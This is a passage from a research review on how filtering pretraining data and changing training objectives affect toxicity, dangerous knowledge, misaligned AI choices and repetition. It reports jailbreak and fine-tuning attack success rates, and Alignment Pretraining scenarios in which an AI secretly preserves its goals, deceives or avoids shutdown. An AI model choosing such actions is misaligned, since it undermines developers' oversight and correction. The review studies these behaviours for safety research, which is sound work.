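| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

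The base model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the one trained without it, as supporters of filtering would expect. But it became the less toxic of the two once the researchers applied any of these methods. The advantage was large with preference training and steering, and small with supervised fine-tuning. It was greatest when 4chan made up roughly 10% to 15% of the data, depending on the method, and began to shrink at higher percentages.

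Li and colleagues propose that the model trained on 4chan forms a cleaner internal representation of toxicity. A language model represents concepts as directions in a space of internal numbers. It has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of a concept as its greatest overlap with any other:

E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, over all j other than i

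Here v(i) is the direction for concept i, scaled to length one. The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it points the same way as another or the opposite way. If the direction for toxicity largely overlaps with the direction for, say, medical language, pushing the model away from toxicity also makes it worse at writing about medicine.

To see how data affects this overlap, Li and colleagues trained a toy model that had to fit twelve simple patterns into four dimensions. The largest overlap must be at least about 0.43, however evenly the patterns are arranged. Patterns that were well represented in the training data had an average entanglement of around 0.8. Rare patterns started out more entangled and approached that level as the researchers added examples.

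The evidence from the full-sized models is more modest. The researchers trained simple classifiers called probes to detect toxic text from the activity of individual parts of each model. Adding 4chan data raised the probes' average accuracy by only about one percentage point, although it also increased the number of parts whose probes were especially accurate. Steering adjusts only the 30 most useful parts, so a few highly accurate probes could matter more than the average. The proposed mechanism is plausible, but a one-point difference is weak support for it.

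Strong steering also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its average error from 2.62 to 3.23. That is roughly the difference between choosing among 14 equally likely tokens and choosing among 25. Some of the very low toxicity scores may therefore come from text that is worse in general. Weak steering raised the error only to 2.65.

A fairer comparison uses settings at which steering harmed the two models' language about equally. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the other raised prediction error to similar levels, 2.85 and 2.88. At those settings, the 4chan model was still much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The preference training result is more convincing, because toxicity fell on both tests and prediction error was nearly the same with and without 4chan.

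The experiment tested adding a huge amount of toxic text, so it is weak evidence about ordinary filtering, which removes most of the small amount already present. Li and colleagues treat C4 as clean, but it contains some toxic documents, so both models were trained on some abuse. A developer who followed this recipe would also depend heavily on the later stages. Without steering, an automated attack that searches for text to append to a harmful request succeeded 82% of the time against the 4chan model and 80% of the time against the other. Strong steering reduced those rates to 38.5% and 46%, respectively.

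### Learning from harmful text without imitating it

When a model is trained in the ordinary way on a forum thread that contains an insult, it learns to write the insult and also learns how people respond to one. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) try to teach a model how people respond to insults without teaching it to write them.

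In ordinary pretraining, the penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token, so training makes the token more probable. The new method uses a classifier to label risky passages, then changes the penalty for the tokens in them. In the "masked" version, the penalty is zero, so the model isn't directly trained to produce those tokens. In the "unlikelihood" version, the penalty is −log(1 − p), which grows with p, so training makes the token less probable.

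The risky tokens stay in the model's input either way. Suppose one person in a thread calls another an idiot, and a moderator replies, "Please don't insult other members." The model isn't trained to write "idiot", but it is trained to predict the moderator's reply, which is easier if it has learned that "idiot" is an insult.

Wang and colleagues tested this near the end of pretraining, on a one-billion-parameter model whose training data had passed a strict toxicity filter. They trained it on four billion more tokens, about 5% of which came from Reddit documents that had failed the filter. Then they measured how toxic its output was and how well a probe could use its internal activations to separate toxic comments from harmless ones.

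Ordinary training on the Reddit documents made the model better at recognizing toxicity but also much more toxic. Both versions of the new method improved recognition even more, and the model's output was far less toxic than after ordinary training. This remained true after supervised fine-tuning. The original model, which had seen none of the Reddit documents, wrote the least toxic text but was also the worst at recognizing toxicity.

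The posts added in the 4chan experiment were informal and conversational as well as abusive, and a comparison model from Wang and colleagues helps to interpret the results. They trained it on only the harmless sentences from the Reddit documents, and its recognition did not improve. Training on forum talk was therefore not enough without the toxic sentences themselves.

A second experiment applied the same idea to facts about fictional authors, treating only the authors' names as risky tokens. After ordinary training, 34.3% of the model's answers contained a name from the data, compared with 4.1% for the masked version and 1.5% for the unlikelihood version. The masked and unlikelihood versions still learned many of the facts, but they gave fully correct answers to 20.8% and 22.3% of the questions, compared with 28.2% after ordinary training.

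The method depends on the classifier that labels the risky passages. Unlikelihood training is especially sensitive to mistakes, because it teaches the model to avoid any harmless words the classifier flags. It also made the model slightly worse at predicting harmless Reddit text. Wang and colleagues did not train a model from scratch this way or test whether it resists attempts to make it misbehave. When a probe detects toxicity in a model's internal numbers, that is evidence that the information is there, but the model may not use it when it replies.

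### Evidence that exposure is not always necessary

Other experiments suggest that a model doesn't have to see harmful text before it can refuse. Rathi and Radford found that models trained with medical text filtered out could still distinguish medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model could, and the gap shrank as the models grew. Models trained with only individual tokens removed were as easy to teach to refuse medical questions as an unfiltered model, or easier. But when whole documents had been removed, the same teaching made the model refuse harmless everyday requests too. The problem may therefore come from removing whole documents rather than from filtering itself, although a medical question is probably easier to recognize than a veiled insult.

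Filtering also showed no sign of backfiring in the image experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, since models trained on fewer unsafe pictures produced fewer of them. But further training on entirely safe pictures made every model produce unsafe pictures more often. The rate rose by 8.7 percentage points even for the model initially trained on no detected unsafe pictures.

*Beyond Safe Data* comes closest to a test in which the researchers know exactly what a model was trained on. They invented drugs and their effects and trained small models on sentences about them. A sentence such as "drug B leads to heart failure" counted as safe, because patients need to know about side effects. A sentence naming a drug that someone could use to cause heart failure counted as harmful.

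A filter removed every harmful sentence, but after benign fine-tuning the model still answered 43.2% of harmful requests, because it could infer the answers by working backward from the safe sentences. Rewriting the harmful sentences as warnings led to a higher rate, 62.0%. Maini and colleagues found the opposite. The difference may be because the rewriting here followed fixed templates instead of producing varied explanations. When the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned a harmful effect, the rate fell almost to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions also fell, from 73.5% to 53.9%. These results may not carry over to insults, which a model can produce without special knowledge.

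The most effective method kept the filtered data and taught the model to check itself by inserting a short verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", after each passage of training text. In the invented world, this lowered the rate to 2.2% without reducing accuracy on harmless questions. The researchers also tried it on real web text with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, whose attack success rate stayed near zero after math training. Writing such verdicts gives a model regular practice at judging text, which may matter more than how much harmful text is in its training data.

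The same researchers retested SafeLM, the finished model from Maini and colleagues. After they trained it on harmful answers, its attack success rate rose above 75%, and it stayed above 60% even with the decoding method that avoids harm tags. The self-checking model's rate was only 7.0% when the developer mixed in some of the original post-training examples and controlled how the model was run, but it rose to 79.5% without those protections. Neither approach reliably safeguards a model that anyone can download and retrain.

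### Whether the effect survives at scale

All of these language models are small by current standards. Most have one to two billion parameters, and the largest self-checking model has four billion. The main results also cover only toxic text and compliance with dangerous requests, so they are a poor guide to flattery or unwelcome affection.

Lu and colleagues provide the most useful evidence about scale, although they varied the length of training rather than model size. Adding 500 million tokens of harmful scenarios and critiques after 49 billion tokens of pretraining preserved 9.1 percentage points of refusal on their full set of test requests. After 504 billion tokens, the same addition preserved 3.0 points, though results varied enough between runs that the true effect could be zero. After four trillion tokens, it preserved about 0.5 points.

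The share of critiques in the training data seems to matter more than the absolute amount. When the researchers added only 5 million tokens of critiques to the early model, about the same share as 500 million out of four trillion, the effect nearly vanished there too. A developer with a four-trillion-token corpus would need about 40 billion tokens of critiques to match the original 1% share. That is feasible, since Maini and colleagues generated 100 billion tokens of rewritten text, but Lu and colleagues did not test whether it would restore the protection.

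## Why does filtering work better for dangerous knowledge than for behavior?

Filtering works best when a developer wants a model not to know something. Facts about an obscure technical subject appear in relatively few documents, and a model that has never read those documents usually can't guess the facts. Rudeness and agreement need no special facts, so a model can produce them from ordinary language. This explanation fits most of the evidence but is still a hypothesis, and a 2026 experiment found a kind of behavior that does respond to filtering.

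### Withholding a whole subject

*Deep Ignorance* makes the strongest case for filtering. Its researchers, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tried to keep a model from learning dual-use biology, meaning research that serves medicine but could also help someone cause harm. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some with documents on that subject and some without. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, so the amount of training can't explain the differences between them.

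A technical subject is easier to filter because it has its own vocabulary. The filter uses a list of 6,178 technical terms to pick out documents that contain at least two of them, and a classifier then decides which of those to delete. The strictest version skipped the classifier and deleted every document the list picked out, which was 8.42% of documents in the main part of pretraining. On a labeled test set, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, although more than half of those it flagged were harmless. By comparison, Perspective API found only about half of the toxic pages in the test by Mendu and colleagues. Even with both stages, filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

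The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about the subject, where guessing would score about 25%. Across two versions of the test, the unfiltered model averaged 39.7% and the strictly filtered one 29.9%, so the filter removed about two thirds of the model's advantage over guessing. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the filtered one scored 24.4%, no better than chance. Filtering barely changed the average on four tests of general ability, which went from 56.1% to 55.5%. When the researchers used the classifier throughout, the filtered model averaged slightly higher on these tests than the unfiltered one.

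Even the unfiltered model scored only 43% on the version of the test that shows all the answer options. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size with much more training, scored 65%. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the filter would work in a model that learns more from each document.

Anyone can download a model with public weights and train it further, and safeguards added in post-training usually fail within a few hundred steps of this. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject. Further training on harmless encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid the post-training safeguards that the researchers tried for comparison. In the image experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, however, harmless further training removed part of filtering's benefit.

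The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not much for someone who already has the equipment and expertise. They expect good training material to be harder to get, since the dataset and tests they used cost earlier researchers more than $200,000 to make. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) use new experiments with the same models to dispute that missing information explains the resistance at all.

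### Facts and habits

These results seem to conflict with the experiments by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, in which models trained on cleaner text were sometimes harder to make safe. *Deep Ignorance* proposes that the results differ because the filters were meant to remove different things. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small part of the corpus, so a developer can withhold it. A propensity, such as a tendency to be rude or to go along with harmful requests, mostly requires a certain style of response, which a model can pick up from almost any text in which people talk to each other. The idea that a model must see bad examples to resist them might therefore hold for propensities but not for knowledge.

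Partial success is also more useful when filtering knowledge than when filtering behavior. Technical instructions with one wrong step may be useless, so a filter that leaves a model with patchy, unreliable knowledge has mostly succeeded. A filter that only makes a model's insults clumsier, or its agreement with bigoted remarks more awkward, has not prevented either behavior.

*Deep Ignorance* tested its explanation by trying several ways to get two chat models to comply with 250 harmful requests. Both were 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one to retraining on harmful answers, and it was substantially more vulnerable to few-shot prompts, which place examples of the unwanted behavior before the request.

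The explanation predicts this result, but the comparison wasn't controlled. The chat models were a quarter the size of the biology models and had gone through post-training. The tests also differed, since the biology questions measured whether a model could pick the right answer, while the harmful requests measured whether it tried to help and how well it succeeded. A cleaner test would filter one subject out of one model's training data, then separately measure how often the model tries to answer questions about that subject and how often it gets them right.

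Rathi and Radford give some indication of how such a test might turn out. They asked everyday health questions of models trained without medical text. The models often still tried to answer but were badly wrong, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The filter had removed most of the knowledge needed to answer correctly but not the tendency to answer.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviors. It adds that researchers don't yet fully understand how the contents of training data lead to particular abilities.

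### Removing single tokens

Deleting whole documents is an imprecise way to withhold a subject. If a gardening page contains one sentence on treating a rash, a developer must either keep the sentence or lose the page. Models can also learn from small fragments. GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through its English training pages.

Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. A small classifier uses the words on both sides of each token to estimate whether it belongs to a medical passage. The milder version leaves the flagged tokens in the model's input, much like the "masked" training that Wang and colleagues tried on Reddit text. The stricter version replaces them with a placeholder, so they never reach the model.

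The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. With the stricter method, the largest model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they deleted whole documents instead, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one thirtieth of the computation. Models trained on filtered data scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores in subjects far from medicine didn't noticeably fall, though token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores.

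Filtering also became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for developers of much larger models. The trend might not continue indefinitely. Rathi and Radford suggest that a sufficiently capable model could learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses. In a separate test with models of up to 521 million parameters, they added mistakes to the classifier's labels, and even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A lower threshold for removing text can partly make up for a poor classifier.

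Rathi and Radford hypothesize that their results probably extend to filtering for alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend. They mention removing text that gives a model undesirable character traits, stories about AI systems that turn against people, and information about how researchers test and monitor models. Their evidence better supports filtering out information about testing methods, which is factual and uses technical terms, as medicine does, than filtering out a trait such as rudeness.

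According to the paper's analysis of refusals, token filtering probably made refusals easy to teach because the models only had to notice unfamiliar words. The same models struggled to tell papers on neurology from papers on infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar. A model can't recognize toxic language this way, because it will have read a word like "pig" in stories about farms.

### A propensity that responds to filtering

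If propensities didn't depend on particular documents, removing a subject from the training data should not change how a model behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with text about AI itself. The web contains many stories and essays about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model that learns to predict such text might behave like those systems when told to act as an AI.

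The researchers compared four main models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on unfiltered text. For another, they replaced most discussion of AI with other text, using a word list that flagged 9.30% of the data in the main stage of pretraining. The other two were trained on unfiltered text plus roughly 1% synthetic documents, which described AI systems behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other. An additional model combined filtering with the documents about good behavior.

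The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve the AI's own goals. Other scenarios involve deception, flattery or avoiding shutdown. The researchers based 2,671 of the scenarios on articles and interviews about AI safety and wrote the synthetic documents to match them. They based the other 1,503 on a textbook and wrote no matching documents, to see whether any effect would carry over. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. The last column gives results after post-training, with a system prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

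| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, plus text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Unfiltered, plus text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Text about AI removed, plus text about well-behaved AI | 4% | 4% | 7% |

Filtering lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 percentage points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions, so filtering can change at least some behavioral tendencies. Adding text about well-behaved AI worked much better, including on the textbook questions, but it slightly lowered average scores on general tests after post-training, by 2 to 4 points.

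The size of the filtering effect is uncertain. A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, and the unfiltered model scored close to that. It also had the strongest tendency to pick an answer by its position. Because the researchers presented every question in both orders, this tendency would push its score toward 50%. Some of the apparent improvement from filtering may therefore reflect a weaker position bias rather than better behavior. But a lack of knowledge about AI can't by itself explain the filtered model's 31%, because a model with no knowledge of how an AI should act would also score around 50%. The researchers trained each model only once, so chance may also have affected the results.

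Post-training reduced the advantage of filtering on the article questions from 14 points to 6. Oddly, after post-training, the model trained with extra text about badly behaved AI had a lower rate of bad behavior than the unfiltered model, 21% against 34%. The 4chan experiment by Li and colleagues had a similar result. But when Tice and colleagues added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the rate after post-training was about 42%, so exposure to bad examples doesn't reliably help.

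The experiment may be consistent with the explanation in *Deep Ignorance* if these choices depend partly on something like factual knowledge. A model can learn from its training data what "an AI" typically does, just as it can learn what a customs officer does. Most of that information is in documents that mention AI, so developers can find it with a word list. A developer may then mainly need to ask how much an unwanted behavior depends on an identifiable set of documents. By this standard, an AI's attitude to being shut down is a better target for filtering than its manners.

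Adding text may have worked better than filtering because it showed the model what to do. Many of the synthetic documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, while the filtered model had read almost nothing about AI in such situations. Adding text did not help in the same way with knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* tested mixing false biology into the training data of a filtered model to make the model even less informed. This had no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the model's scores on the biology questions often went up. Filtering can be enough to keep a model ignorant because ignorance only requires that documents be missing, whereas good behavior has to be learned.

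The improvement may be narrow. Tice and colleagues found that their synthetic documents had little effect on broad personality traits such as agreeableness. Fiction with kind or steadfast AI characters was also much less effective than documents describing what an AI does in situations like those in the questions. A developer who wants a chatbot to be polite probably can't rely on adding stories about AI systems that accept being shut down.

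OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, gives another reason for caution, although it did not test filtering. OpenAI trained a model similar to o4-mini, its 2025 reasoning model, on about 340 million tokens of the same synthetic documents, and then trained it to reason about mathematics and code. On the original two-choice questions, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI did best and the one trained on documents about badly behaved AI did worst, as expected, but the differences were smaller than in the original experiment. There was no consistent difference between the two on more realistic tests of conversations and of tasks that the model carries out on its own. OpenAI used far less synthetic text than the original experiment and added it only late, so using more text or adding it earlier might have a larger effect.

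### What a conversation can put back

A filtered model can still use a fact it never learned if that fact appears in the conversation. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of biology papers, asked with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary. They had trained on enough other scientific writing to find the answer in an unfamiliar passage.

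This matters most for chatbots that can search the web, because a search can retrieve the documents the developer removed. A person who can find the right document could often read it without a chatbot's help, which makes the added danger smaller. But a model can also explain a difficult passage or combine several, and filtering doesn't remove those abilities.

The researchers found that a post-training method called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, made filtered models much worse at using the supplied passages. Filtering and circuit breaking therefore complement each other. No combination they tried still worked when they both retrained the model and supplied the passages.

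A company that keeps its model's weights private could make use of the same weakness. It could filter a subject out of the model and store the removed documents in a separate database, which the chatbot would search only when answering trusted users. A medical researcher could then get detailed help that the general public could not.

### A rare fact and a flirtatious reply

Suppose only a few dozen technical papers describe the exact settings of a hazardous industrial process. A developer can search the training data for the process's name and specialized terms, then delete those papers and pages that quote them. If a user asks for the settings, a model trained without this material may still try to answer, but it will probably get some of them wrong. The filter could fail if it missed a copy, if the user pasted in one of the papers, or if the model could work out the settings from related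 facts, as the models in *Beyond Safe Data* did with invented drugs. Each of these failures involves a particular piece of information that the developer can look for.

Suppose a user thanks a chatbot for a pasta recipe and it replies, "I was hoping you'd write again. I always miss you in the evenings." A toxicity filter would be unlikely to remove these words from the training data, because they are affectionate and would be welcome between partners. They are unwelcome here because a chatbot is saying them to a user, and a list of technical terms can't identify that situation.

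A developer could try deleting all romantic text, including novels, letters and advice columns. The model would then be worse at helping with a wedding speech, or at advising someone whose colleague won't stop flirting with them. It could still write an affectionate message, because the remaining text would include people writing about how they miss their parents, dogs and home towns. Even clumsy flirting can make a user uncomfortable, whereas partial knowledge of an industrial process may be useless.

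The results from Tice and colleagues suggest that a developer might do better to add text in which an assistant stays friendly without becoming intimate. They did not test flirtation, though, and OpenAI's results suggest that any improvement could appear in a multiple-choice test but not in real conversations.

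## How does training to predict likely text produce unwanted replies?

In 2015, Google developed Smart Reply, an email feature that suggests short answers. An early prototype suggested "I love you" in response to almost anything. Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015) explains that the system was producing likely replies, as its developers had trained it to do. People write "Thanks", "Sounds good" and "I love you" so often that the system defaulted to these phrases when its confidence was low. A Google product announcement with the same title reports that employees testing the feature got the "I love you" suggestion at work.

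Filtering out toxic emails would not have stopped the system from suggesting "I love you", because the phrase isn't toxic and most of the people who wrote it presumably had good reason to. It became unwelcome only when the system suggested it to someone replying to a colleague.

### Why a common reply wins

Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016), in *Smart Reply*, describe how the finished system worked. They trained a model on emails and the replies that people had sent, about 85 million pairs. Training adjusted the model to give those replies the highest possible probability. For a single reply, the quantity to maximize is:

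log P(reply | message) = Σ log p(next token | message and reply so far)

The sum runs over the tokens of the reply. Each token's probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0, and the sum gets closer to 0 as the model gives each token a higher probability. Pretraining a chatbot uses the same kind of sum over every token in the corpus, without dividing the text into messages and replies.

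The system then used the same probability to rank possible replies. Suppose a colleague emails about a budget that needs checking, and the model assigns these (invented) probabilities:

| Reply | Probability after this message | Frequency among all replies | First number divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I love you" | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| "I'll do it tonight" | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 |

Ranking by likelihood puts "I love you" first. The last column measures how much more likely a reply is after the budget email than after messages in general. The email makes "I love you" less likely than usual and "I'll do it tonight" twenty times more likely, so dividing each reply's likelihood by its overall frequency reverses the order. Google fixed the prototype with a similar correction.

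One reason a model would give "I love you" a 3% chance after an email about a budget is that a more specific reply can be worded in many ways. The probability of agreeing to do a task is split among replies such as "I'll do it tonight", "Will do this evening" and "On it, you'll have it by tomorrow", while "I love you" has one standard wording. Kannan and colleagues found that more than 40% of a sample of 10 million short email replies occurred only once.

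A model also tends to favor stock phrases when it is uncertain which reply fits. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) prove a simple version of this in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* In their setup, there are n equally common kinds of message, each with its own proper reply. People give the proper reply with probability 1 − p and an easy, all-purpose reply with probability p. If a model cannot tell the kinds apart, it maximizes likelihood by giving probability p to the easy reply and (1 − p)/n to each proper one.

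In a simple example, messages come in 50 equally common kinds, each with its own proper reply, but people answer 5% of messages of every kind with "Thanks" instead. If a model doesn't know which kind it is answering, the best probabilities it can give are 5% for "Thanks" and 0.95/50, or 1.9%, for each proper reply. "Thanks" therefore ranks first, although 95% of people would have written something more specific.

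### Dull replies and agreeable ones

A chatbot can overuse a phrase that is uncommon in its training data. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a chatbot on movie subtitles and asked it, "what is your name?" Its top-ranked answer was "I don't know", and answers such as "My name is Robert" ranked much lower. Only 0.45% of the training sentences contained the words "I don't know". Yet that phrase and three others, including "Oh my god", made up 32% of everything the chatbot wrote in their test.

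They proposed scoring each reply T to a message S by

log p(T | S) − λ log p(T)

where p(T) is the reply's general probability and λ sets how heavily to penalize common replies. A λ of 0 gives the ordinary ranking, and a λ of 1 gives the full division in the budget example. In that example, any λ above about 0.1 is enough to put "I'll do it tonight" first.

Fluent sentences also have a high general probability, so the formula can give ungrammatical ones a higher score. An odd string of words with a probability of 0.0001 after the budget email and 0.000001 in general would score 100 under full division, higher than both replies. Li, Galley and colleagues addressed this in one version by applying the penalty only to the first few words. In another, they had the model list grammatical candidates in the usual way, then reranked them partly by how well each reply predicted the message. On the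 movie subtitles, the first version more than tripled the number of distinct words relative to the length of the output. On Twitter conversations, human judges preferred the second version to the ordinary chatbot by a modest margin.

The correction makes replies more relevant, but not necessarily more appropriate. The ordinary chatbot answered a Twitter message ending "I know you love me and I love you" with "I love you so much", while the corrected one answered "I love you too, baby." Dividing by overall frequency removes affection unrelated to the message, but it doesn't stop the chatbot from returning affection.

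The correction doesn't stop the model from favoring agreeable replies either. Kannan and colleagues show the top ten replies to "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?" before and after their correction. Before it, nine accepted the invitation and one asked what time. After it, the generic "Yes!" was gone, but all ten accepted. The correction lowers the ranking of generic replies, and acceptances such as "Sure, I'll be there" are specific to invitations.

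Kannan and colleagues think the model's strong tendency to say yes reflects how people write emails, since refusals may be rarer and less direct. If so, the bias comes from the data, but a filter for toxic text would not remove it. They solved it with a rule: if the suggestions included a yes but no refusal, the system searched again among refusals only and put the best one in third place.

They also worried about replies that were frequent but unsuitable, such as "thanks hon!" and "Leave me alone". Removing words from the model's vocabulary would have blocked profanity but not these replies, so the system could choose only from a list of approved replies. That works for short emails, but a chatbot that has to explain fractions or draft a speech can't pick its answers from a list.

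Part of the trouble in these results came from how the models chose replies, not from the training objective, because Li, Galley and colleagues trained their models in the ordinary way and applied the formula only when choosing a reply. Each training example has one true continuation, but over many similar messages the objective favors a model that matches the whole range of what people say. *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (2023), a survey of chatbot failures, therefore goes too far in arguing that an objective with only one true next token cannot capture the diversity of conversation. The difficulty is that many messages have few close matches in the training data.

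### Which mistakes the objective penalizes

The likelihood objective's penalty, −log p, is much larger for some mistakes than for others. Suppose people answer a certain kind of complaint with an apology one time in a hundred. A model that gives the apology the correct probability of 0.01 incurs a penalty of 4.6 each time one appears. A model that gives it a probability of one in a million incurs a penalty of 13.8.

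Now suppose a model predicts real replies in the right proportions but also gives 1% of its probability to insults that nobody in the training data wrote. This makes every real reply 1% less probable, which adds only about 0.01 to the penalty. Averaged over all replies, ruling out the apology adds about eight times as much to the penalty as allowing the insults.

An unsure model therefore does better by covering everything people might say than by including only what they would certainly say. Insults would still be rare in the example, appearing once in a hundred replies if the system chose words at random according to their probabilities, and never if it always chose the most likely reply. But the objective only weakly pushes the model to remove that last 1%, and it penalizes an insult no more than a harmless reply that nobody wrote.

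### Repetition as a test case

Researchers debating whether the training data or the training objective causes unwanted output have studied repetition most closely. A program can count repetition exactly, and it doesn't depend on toxic text, though it is a different kind of failure from an insult or a sexual advance.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, trained a model on over 100 million words of Wikipedia articles. They gave it the openings of other articles and had it continue them by always choosing the most probable next word. On average, 43% of the word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. One continuation about the languages in a song ended by repeating "Portuguese" over and over. The model also predicted about 40% fewer different words than appeared in the real text.

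Welleck and colleagues blame the likelihood objective for two reasons. First, it rewards a good overall spread of probabilities and puts little weight on which word is ranked most probable, although this kind of decoding uses that word. Second, it trains the model only to continue human text. A model that writes a whole paragraph has to continue its own text, so its small errors build up.

Their remedy is the unlikelihood loss, the −log(1 − p) penalty that Wang, Finlayson and colleagues later used on toxic Reddit passages. Welleck and colleagues added it to the usual penalty, once for each unwanted token. To reduce repetition, they treated every earlier word in the passage as unwanted, except when it was the actual next word. This lowered the share of repeated four-word sequences from 44.2% to 28.3%. They then had the model write continuations during training and penalized the repeated sequences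 in those, which lowered the share further, to 5.8%. The model became only slightly worse at predicting text. When both models used beam search, a method that tracks several candidate texts at once, human readers preferred the new model's text to the original's 82% of the time.

The training articles were the same, so this is good evidence that the objective matters. Researchers soon applied the method to chatbots. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) reports that chatbots trained this way repeated themselves less, copied less from the conversation and used more rare words. When applied to examples that people had labeled as contradictory, the method also made chatbots contradict themselves less. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) combines the loss with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring the text it produces. Welleck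 and colleagues also mention a related method that He and Glass used against both malicious and generic replies. In principle, then, a developer can train a model not to write unwanted text, provided that someone can identify it.

Others found unlikelihood training less reliable. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) mainly criticizes it for lowering the probability of an unwanted word without directing the freed probability toward the right one, so some of it goes to words unrelated to the passage. When there are many unwanted words at once, the method may even raise the probability of some of them. Treating every earlier word as unwanted also makes the training signal noisy, since good writing reuses words.

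Jiang and colleagues instead trained GPT-2 to rank the correct next word above recent words. Repeated four-word sequences fell from 50.9% to 0.8%, compared with 14.4% for the fuller version of unlikelihood training. However, this was below the 1.1% found in human text, and the model's error measure on short passages more than doubled.

### The case for blaming the data

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, call the likelihood explanation superficial. They argue that a model repeats itself because it learned from repetitive text. They sorted the passages in each of five text collections by how repetitive they were, divided each collection into six parts with equal word counts, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Within each collection, the models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text.

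They also tested a method called repetition dropout, which keeps the ordinary objective and the full Wikipedia collection. During training, it randomly hides earlier occurrences of a repeated phrase, so the model has to predict the later words without copying. For comparison, they hid the same number of words chosen at random. The table includes their own test of the simpler, word-by-word version of unlikelihood training. Perplexity measures prediction error and is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among.

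| Training method | Repeated four-word sequences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary likelihood | 32.6% | 22.0 |
| Random words hidden | 22.7% | 23.5 |
| Word-by-word unlikelihood | 22.9% | 21.9 |
| Repeated phrases hidden | 2.1% | 28.3 |
| Human text | 0.3% | not applicable |

Hiding repeated phrases reduced repetition far more than hiding random words did, even though the model still trained on the likelihood objective. That objective therefore does not inevitably cause heavy repetition. The higher perplexity suggests the model lost something useful, because real articles do return to their subject.

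Li, Lan and colleagues argue that rival methods work for the same reason. One of these methods reduces the training signal for words that have already appeared in the passage. When they applied it only to words in repeated phrases, about a fifth of the total, it worked nearly as well as the full method. Applying it to a random fifth worked less well.

Repetition dropout changes how the model learns from text without deleting any of it, so it is as much a change to training as to data. This weakens the experiment as evidence about data. The models also repeated themselves more than ten times as often as the text they learned from. The data can explain why one model repeats itself more than another, but something else must explain why they all repeat more than their training text does. Ordinary filtering would not help much, because about half of the repetitions that Li, Lan and colleagues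 examined served a grammatical purpose, and most of the rest kept an article on its subject or reflected a lack of other ways to say something.

The choice of examples for further training also had a large effect on repetition. Meta's Llama 2 repeated 47.8% of its two-word sequences before further training. The share fell to 15.1% after training on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, and rose to 54.1% after training on examples built from Wikipedia. The Wikipedia examples were about twice as repetitive as Alpaca, but the two sets differed in many other ways.

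### How far data and objective can be separated

Newer work on reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, suggests that training data alone doesn't explain why models repeat themselves. Pipis and colleagues gave several of these models problems from a high-school mathematics contest and counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained on the output of the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of its answers when it always chose the most probable token, while the larger model looped in 4%. If the small model had learned to imitate the larger one perfectly, it would not loop so much more often.

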